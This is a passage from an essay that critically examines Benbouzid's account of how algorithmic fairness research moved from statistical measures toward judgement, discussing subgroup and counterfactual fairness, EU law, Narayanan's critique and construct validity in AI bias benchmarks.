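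Hardt's team say that calibration alone does not rule out discrimination as they define it, but the other two reasons fit their paper less well. They call their measure task-specific because it uses the recorded outcome, so they did not have to interpret what they knew about each applicant. Their method also treats groups differently, since it often sets a separate passing score for each.

Hardt's team openly wanted to avoid "subjective interpretation". They said that the distance in Dwork's measure could be hard to find, and offered their own measure as a way around this. Theirs also relies on recorded outcomes, which statistical parity ignores. A program that reproduces those outcomes perfectly always satisfies equalised odds, and the team thought that such a program could "hardly be considered discriminatory". But it could well be discriminatory if the record is distorted, as in the policing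 example earlier.

Hardt's team also proved that their approach had a limit. They imagined two cases in which a lender's most accurate score draws on different information. In the first, it uses something like the language an applicant speaks at home, which reveals the applicant's group. In the second, it uses wealth, which differs between groups and directly affects repayment. Most people would judge these cases differently, but the team constructed them so that the figures for group, score and outcome were identical. No test that uses only those figures can distinguish the cases, so someone has to say what the information means or what causes what.

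### Subgroups and counterfactuals

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, showed that a program could be fair to each group by the group measures and still be very unfair to people who belong to two of them. Suppose 100 Black men, 100 Black women, 100 white men and 100 white women apply for a benefit, and the program accepts all the Black men and white women and nobody else. It accepts half of the Black applicants, half of the white applicants, half of the men and half of the women, but it rejects every Black woman and every white man.

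Kearns and colleagues therefore required parity across a large family of subgroups. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a compact version of the rule, in which

|Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | in *c*) − Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | not in *c*)| ≤ *ε*

for every subgroup *c* in the family, where *ε* is the largest gap anyone will tolerate. For Black women in the example, the gap is between 0 of 100 and 200 of 300, or 67 percentage points. Checking every subgroup can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, but Kearns's team found that ordinary learning methods worked well on a real dataset with 18 protected attributes.

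Benbouzid calls this an infinite regress, in which groups get smaller until they reach the individual, and he presents individual fairness as its end point. Kearns's team deliberately stopped before that point. Any imperfect program is unfair to the group made up of exactly the people it got wrong, so it cannot be fair to every possible subgroup. Someone therefore has to decide which attributes and combinations matter. After that, the measure requires no judgement about how similar two people are. The team recommended it partly because individual fairness requires stronger assumptions.

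Also in 2017, Matt Kusner and colleagues, several of them at the Alan Turing Institute in London, proposed counterfactual fairness. A decision is fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. For a person with characteristics *x* in group *a*, and any other group *a*′, this means

Pr(*Ŷ*(*a*) = 1 | *x*, *a*) = Pr(*Ŷ*(*a*′) = 1 | *x*, *a*),

where *Ŷ*(*a*′) is the decision in the imagined world where only the person's group, and whatever it causes, had been different. To work this out, a developer draws a diagram with arrows from causes to effects.

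Suppose a hiring program gives five points for each year of experience and accepts anyone with at least 45 points. A woman with eight years scores 40 and is rejected. The developer's diagram has an arrow from sex to experience, because employers and families expect women to take time off for children, and the developer estimates that she lost two years of experience as a result. As a man she would have had ten years and scored 50, so the decision is unfair. If another developer leaves out the arrow, she would still have had eight years as a man, and the same decision is fair.

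The causal approach gives the strongest support to Benbouzid's claim that the measures require more and more interpretation. Developers need a theory of discrimination before they can draw a causal graph, so they depend on lawyers, economists and social scientists. Benbouzid also sees the causal approach as a rejection of machine learning's practice of predicting without explaining.

More interpretation doesn't have to mean less realism. In a causal diagram, an arrow from sex to experience is a claim about how the world works, and it can be false. In Leo Breiman's terms, the causal researchers moved from the approach that treats the process that produced the data as unknown to the one that tries to model it. They trust the recorded data less than Hardt's team did, but they assume real causes produced it.

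### Questioning the categories

Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann challenged that assumption in "What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?", presented at the field's main conference in 2020. As Benbouzid explains their objection, a counterfactual test treats sex or race like a drug in a trial, which a doctor can replace with a placebo while everything else about the patient stays the same. But being a woman in a given society partly consists of how others treat women and what they expect of them. Without that treatment and those expectations, it is unclear what would be left for the test to change.

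They proposed replacing causal diagrams with constitutive diagrams, which show the social relations that make a category what it is. In the hiring example, the expectation that women will look after children would become part of what being a woman means to employers, rather than an effect of sex. The developer would then have to ask whether it is fair to reward uninterrupted experience when this expectation is part of the category, and how the category's meaning would change if employers stopped expecting women to take career breaks.

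Benbouzid sees this as a further step towards putting conventions at the centre of quantitative work, though he considers the diagrams too new to assess. He acknowledges that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann remain realists about social relations. They treat the categories as conventional but hold that the relations that make up the categories exist before anyone draws the diagram. Benbouzid concludes that this line of research is closer to welfare economics than to the economics of conventions, the school linked to Desrosières.

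He finds a more fully conventionalist proposal in *From reality to world. A critical perspective on AI fairness*, published in 2022 by John-Mathews, the sociologist Dominique Cardon and Christine Balagué. They argue that the limits of "realist" corrections lead people towards "radical responses", which change the format of the data. A realist correction might even out a hiring program's errors between men and women, while a radical response would be to reconsider whether the data should describe applicants in those terms. They also warn that fairness correction is becoming a way of absorbing criticism. They want a space for criticism alongside the algorithm, and a model of shared responsibility. Benbouzid concedes that such work is still not very visible.

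### Benbouzid's order and the dates

Benbouzid presents the measures as a chain from group fairness to subgroups, individuals, causes, and finally the categories themselves. The table lists the same measures in order of publication.

| First published | Measure | Place in his order | What people have to supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Individual fairness | 3 | A distance between people |
| 2016 | Equality of opportunity | 1 | Groups and a trusted record of outcomes |
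| 2017 | Subgroup fairness | 2 | The attributes and combinations that matter |
| 2017 | Counterfactual fairness | 4 | A causal diagram |
| 2020 | Constitutive diagrams | 5 | An account of what makes up a category |
| 2022 | The "radical" response | 6 | New kinds of data and a space for criticism |

Benbouzid himself warns, in the caption to his diagram, whose form he borrowed from the sociologist Bruno Latour, that it does not follow the order in which the measures appeared. That warning would be enough if he wanted only to sort the measures by how much judgement they require. But he also says that he is following the debate over about ten years, and his thesis that machine learning is becoming scientific is a claim about change over time.

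Some of the replies Benbouzid describes did happen. Dwork's team were answering a group measure, statistical parity, and objected in part that it does not protect subgroups. In that sense they had seen the gerrymandering problem six years before Kearns named it. Counterfactual fairness offered a way to define similar individuals, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann replied to the causal approach. But individual fairness dates from 2011, five years before the COMPAS dispute, so it cannot have been an answer to it. In 2016 Hardt and his co-authors moved the other way, from a measure that needed an agreed judgement of similarity to one that could be calculated from the record. Kearns's team also tried to keep assumptions to a minimum.

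With the correct dates, there is a trend towards interpretation only from about 2017, and only in the causal work and the criticism of it. There is even less evidence of a trend away from realism. Statistical parity, which does not rely on recorded outcomes, is older than every measure in the table, and the causal researchers and their critics of 2020 both assume a social world that exists before they describe it. The only remaining evidence is the proposal of 2022, which Benbouzid describes as marginal.

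## The claim that judgement replaces measurement, and the objections

Benbouzid ends the French version by saying that he can't conclude because researchers are still arguing about the measures, but he does draw a conclusion. His argument has five steps, though he doesn't number them.

1. Nobody can optimise fairness from no point of view.
2. The designer of a program therefore has to choose a point of view and justify it.
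3. Objectivity in this field therefore takes the form of trained judgement, in which an expert's practised interpretation is part of being objective.
4. Reasonable partiality therefore replaces neutrality as the value that drives the work. Designers take a side openly and give reasons for it.
5. The field therefore becomes "scientific" by giving up realism.

Few people have taken up this argument. OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly publications, records six citations of the English paper. Fahimi's team, who interviewed computer scientists about their work on fairness, cited the paper for its description of the double demand on researchers. The most useful objections come from people who worked on the same problems but were not replying to Benbouzid.

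### Who should choose

The impossibility theorem supports the first step well, because someone has to decide which condition to give up. Optimisation is still possible after that decision. Once a lender has settled on equality of opportunity, a computer can search for the most accurate program that satisfies it, and someone with different politics can check the result.

It is less clear why the designer should choose, and Benbouzid himself gives a reason for doubt in a box on the law. American courts recognise "disparate impact" and European courts "indirect discrimination", and both use statistics as evidence that unequal results may be unlawful. Benbouzid reports a proposal by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell in "Why fairness cannot be automated" (2021). They studied judgments of the EU's Court of Justice and concluded that a measure called conditional demographic disparity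 was the closest statistical match to the court's approach.

This measure is statistical parity with one or more conditions added. An investigator divides applicants by something that might justify different treatment, such as the job they applied for. Within each division, there is a disparity if a group makes up a larger share of the people rejected than of the people accepted. In this invented example, a firm fills two kinds of job.

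| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women rejected | Men rejected | Women's share of accepted | Women's share of rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office jobs | 32 | 8 | 128 | 32 | 80% | 80% |
| Warehouse jobs | 24 | 96 | 16 | 64 | 20% | 20% |
| Both | 56 | 104 | 144 | 96 | 35% | 60% |

Across the whole firm, women make up 35 per cent of the people accepted and 60 per cent of those rejected, a disparity of 25 percentage points. Within each kind of job, the disparity is zero. The overall disparity arises because most women applied for the office jobs, which were harder to get. This clears the firm only if it is legitimate to condition on the kind of job. If recruiters had steered women towards the office jobs, dividing the figures by job would hide the discrimination.

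Wachter and her co-authors wanted courts to settle such questions. According to Benbouzid, they argued that developers should build an early warning system, which would give courts the statistics they need and alert the people running a program before it does harm. They argued against building systems that detect and correct discrimination automatically, without regard to how local judges interpret the law.

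The EU's AI Act of 2024 also leaves room for judgement. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or lending, to examine their data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and to take appropriate steps against them, but it doesn't prescribe a fairness metric. These duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for uses such as hiring and lending until December 2027 at the latest.

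Benbouzid sees that pursuing social justice and working out what case law requires are different projects, and he says AI systems have to do both at once. But he returns to the designer in his conclusion, and he doesn't explain why the designer's reasons should count for more than a judge's.

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) objects that fairness is a property of the whole arrangement of officials, rules and software that makes a decision, not of the program itself. He argues that statistics about an algorithm are little guide to what happens to people. Narayanan is a computer scientist who co-wrote a leading textbook on fairness with Solon Barocas and Moritz Hardt, and he calls that work "a half-decade-long exercise in disillusionment".

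His best example comes from Kentucky, where judges began to use risk scores when setting bail. White defendants benefited more than Black defendants because judges in mostly white rural counties relaxed bail more in response to the scores than judges in mixed urban counties did. Within any one county, Black and white defendants gained about equally, and the scores were not more racially biased than the judges had been. A fairness test of the scores alone would have missed this difference between counties.

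Narayanan also asks what people would have thought of COMPAS if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. Someone could still object to jailing people for crimes they have not committed, or to scores that defendants can't challenge. In another case, Amazon chose neighbourhoods for free same-day delivery based on cost, and a Black resident's chance of living in one was less than half a white resident's. Scholars can define fairness in ways that support almost any view of how far Amazon should make up for past injustice. Narayanan thinks the public should decide through democratic politics, broadly understood to include public debate as well as elections.

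Benbouzid thinks fairness researchers bring politics into the open, while Narayanan thinks the language of fairness allowed them to treat redistribution as a technical matter and avoid a public argument. Both rely on selected examples. Narayanan says he is generalising broadly, and his verdict that the movement has been "only minimally effective" is an insider's assessment. He also credits the movement with some successes, such as Amazon's decision to scrap a gender-biased program for screening CVs.

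### Trained judgement and reasonable partiality

The atlas of brain-wave recordings shows why trained judgement is a poor model for choosing a fairness measure. Its readers practised on many examples, and doctors could compare a reading with what they knew of the patient's illness. No observation can prove that a designer is right to prefer equal precision to equal false positive rates. Experience can make designers better at foreseeing how each measure will affect different people, but it gives them no special authority over which result people should want.

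Benbouzid also combines trained judgement with Haraway's situated knowledge, although the two are in tension. Trained judgement strengthens experts' authority because they can see what others miss. Situated knowledge gives other people grounds to question that authority, since experts also see things from a particular position. For example, a defendant who has lost a job while waiting in jail knows something about bail that a developer may not.

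The French version gives no test for whether partiality is reasonable. Suppose one lender relaxes its requirements for people from districts where banks used to refuse loans, and another relaxes them for graduates of its founder's university. Both publish the policy and give a reason, the first citing past injustice and the second loyalty. Most people would call only the first policy reasonable, so being open about a policy and giving a reason for it can't be enough to make it reasonable.

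Part of the missing test could be procedural. Dwork's team wanted their measure of similarity to be public and open to revision, and Narayanan asks for goals that reflect a considered compromise between the people affected. But he also warns, following the political scientist Charles Lindblom, that officials usually find out what they value by comparing particular policies, rather than settling their values first and then looking for a policy that fits. So a designer may be unable to justify taking a side properly until people have seen what the program does.

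Another part of the test has to be factual. The first lender's reason fails if banks never refused loans in those districts, and the lender's politics have no bearing on whether they did. Reasonable partiality therefore needs some facts that both sides can check, which is hard to reconcile with giving up realism altogether.

Benbouzid writes that reasonable partiality "in a sense" underlies the development of machine learning in the twenty-first century, as neutrality underlay that of statistics from the nineteenth. The hiring industry is a counterexample, because companies selling automated hiring tools met public distrust with a neutral-looking procedure, much as Porter's engineers did. Narayanan reports that these companies now routinely use bias audits to reassure customers. He knows of none that has let independent auditors test whether its product predicts job performance. When journalists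 digitally added a bookshelf or a pair of glasses to a video of a candidate, a tool called Retorio gave a much higher score.

### Measuring better

An auditor checking whether a hiring tool works would ask whether its scores measure suitability for the job. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) based a research programme on this kind of question, one that rivals Benbouzid's account. They presented the paper at FAccT in 2021, but his French article does not cite it.

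Their simplest example is height. Errors in readings from a ruler tend to cancel out, as they did in the astronomers' observations. When people report their own height on dating websites, the errors don't cancel out, because both men and women tend to exaggerate, men more often and by more.

Poverty, risk and medical need are harder to measure because nobody can observe them directly. Researchers call such things constructs and have to infer them from what they can observe. Jacobs and Wallach argue that many of the harms discussed in fairness research come from a mismatch between the construct and the figure used to measure it.

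One such mismatch occurred in American health care, where hospitals used programs to choose patients for extra help. The programs were meant to find the people with the greatest need for care, but they predicted the cost of care. Black patients had less access to treatment, so they cost less than equally ill white patients, and even a perfect prediction of cost would have picked the wrong people. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined one program and found that only 18 per cent of the patients it selected were Black.

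Construct validity is how far a measure captures what it is supposed to measure. Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to test it, which give evidence for or against a measure rather than a pass or fail. A researcher can check whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct, whether it captures a different construct by mistake, and whether it predicts what it should. Each check depends on what the researcher compares. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools based on arrests, but this would be falsely reassuring if arrests are a poor record of crime.

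Researchers have since applied these ideas to language models, which companies compare using standard sets of tasks called benchmarks. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to language models that grade the output of other models. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that 78.2 per cent came with a definition of what they were meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4 per cent of the articles gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. A second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, and agreement was moderate (average kappa 0.524), so some of the percentages would probably change with different reviewers, especially on questions of interpretation such as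 whether a definition is contested.

For *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs, Wallach and Chouldechova, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for the main analysis. If two benchmarks measure the same thing, they should rank the models in a similar order. Benchmarks for abilities such as reasoning generally did, but those for bias often agreed weakly or not at all. The gender and race versions of one benchmark tended to agree more than two different benchmarks for gender bias did, which suggests that the design of the test affected the rankings more than the kind of bias did.

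BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, seems to measure reasoning ability as well as bias. In a typical question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must say which of them is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A model might choose John because it has absorbed a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Desai's team found that rankings by BBQ accuracy matched those from reasoning benchmarks more closely than those from other bias benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.23. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model, and a company could improve it by making the model better at reasoning, even if the model's stereotypes remained.

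### Whether better measurement needs realism

Jacobs and Wallach call fairness an essentially contested construct, which means that people understand it in several ways that can conflict. They do not assume that fairness is already there to be measured, like the height of a mountain, though asking whether a benchmark really measures bias seems to assume this about bias. In their view, ProPublica and Northpointe were arguing about values, and putting the dispute in mathematical terms hid this from the people it would affect most.

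Their list of tests also includes consequential validity, which concerns what happens when people use a measure. Researchers must ask how the measure changes the world, and also "What world do we wish to live in?" This idea is close to Desrosières' view that statistics partly establish the reality they describe.

A constructivist can therefore use construct validity, provided people first agree on what a figure is for. Hospitals could have offered extra help to the patients who cost most, or to those who lived furthest from a doctor. Once they decided to help those with the greatest need, Obermeyer's team could compare patients' health and show that cost was a poor guide to need. The purpose was a convention, but using cost to measure need was still an error. Accepting both points weakens Benbouzid's contrast between judgement and measurement, since people use judgement to decide what to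 measure, and measurement can then show that they have measured it badly.

The method helps less when people have not agreed on a purpose. Desai's team point out that weak agreement between safety benchmarks may reflect the nature of the concept rather than poor measurement. A realist might then build a better test of bias, while a constructivist might drop the idea that "bias" is one thing, and the correlations alone are not enough to choose between these responses.

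### Science and machine learning as a whole

Benbouzid puts the word "scientific" in quotation marks and does not define it. The best clue to what he means is his use of "applied rationalism", a term from the French philosopher Gaston Bachelard, to describe a constant, fragile tension in FairML between realism and its opposites. If that tension is what makes the field scientific, the field would stop being scientific by turning away from realism.

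His last sentence suggests a more modest reading, since he explains there that by a "realist" conception he means any claim to optimise fairness outside situated knowledge. This realism is much narrower than the metrological realism Desrosières described, because someone can reject it and still believe that a true crime rate exists. On this reading the conclusion is sound, but it adds little to the first step of the argument.

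The French subtitle also says that machine learning becomes scientific, but the evidence and the last sentence are about FairML. Scientists use machine learning for many tasks that don't affect anyone's fair treatment, such as estimating a physical property from an image. Žliobaitė (2025), in *AI in Science*, describes such programs as measuring instruments that learn. The training data and the choices made in building the model become part of the instrument, so two programs can measure the same quantity in systematically different ways, and the scientists who use them often can't see why. This supports Benbouzid's view that such programs contain human choices, but Žliobaitė adds that this does not make measurement arbitrary. Researchers still have to ask whether the output validly measures the quantity they are studying.

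Predictions about society are a harder case, because people can change in response to the categories used to describe them. In *Machine Demons*, the sociologist Pardo-Guerra (2026), who like Narayanan does not cite Benbouzid, considers whether machine learning could become a predictive science of society. He contrasts the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who imagined a being able to calculate the whole future from the laws of motion, with Auguste Comte, who wanted a science of society that described regularities without looking for their ultimate causes. Pardo-Guerra argues that machine learning finds regularities of Comte's kind, and that researchers often interpret them as causes. For example, a model may predict imprisonment from the characteristics of a neighbourhood without showing that those characteristics cause it.

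He gives three reasons why more data and computing power will not remove the limits of such a science. First, social categories vary between places and change as people use them, so a model trained on British census categories may not suit Brazil. Second, data get their meaning from the circumstances in which people produced them, including the decisions that went into the ground truth. A larger dataset combines more of these circumstances and makes them harder to trace. Third, knowledge depends on a community that interprets and accepts claims, whereas a program only processes information. This last reason is partly a matter of definition, because if only a community can have knowledge, no program could produce it alone, however well it predicts or explains.

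Pardo-Guerra agrees with Benbouzid that deciding what counts as a valid measure of class or race is partly a political question. But he sets different conditions for machine learning to be a turning point for social science: it must generate new concepts that are useful for theory, research communities must be able to validate its claims, and someone must connect its patterns to the mechanisms that produce them. He thinks none of these conditions has yet been met. His demand for mechanisms is closer to the causal work on fairness, which assumes real causes behind the data, than to Benbouzid's turn away from realism.
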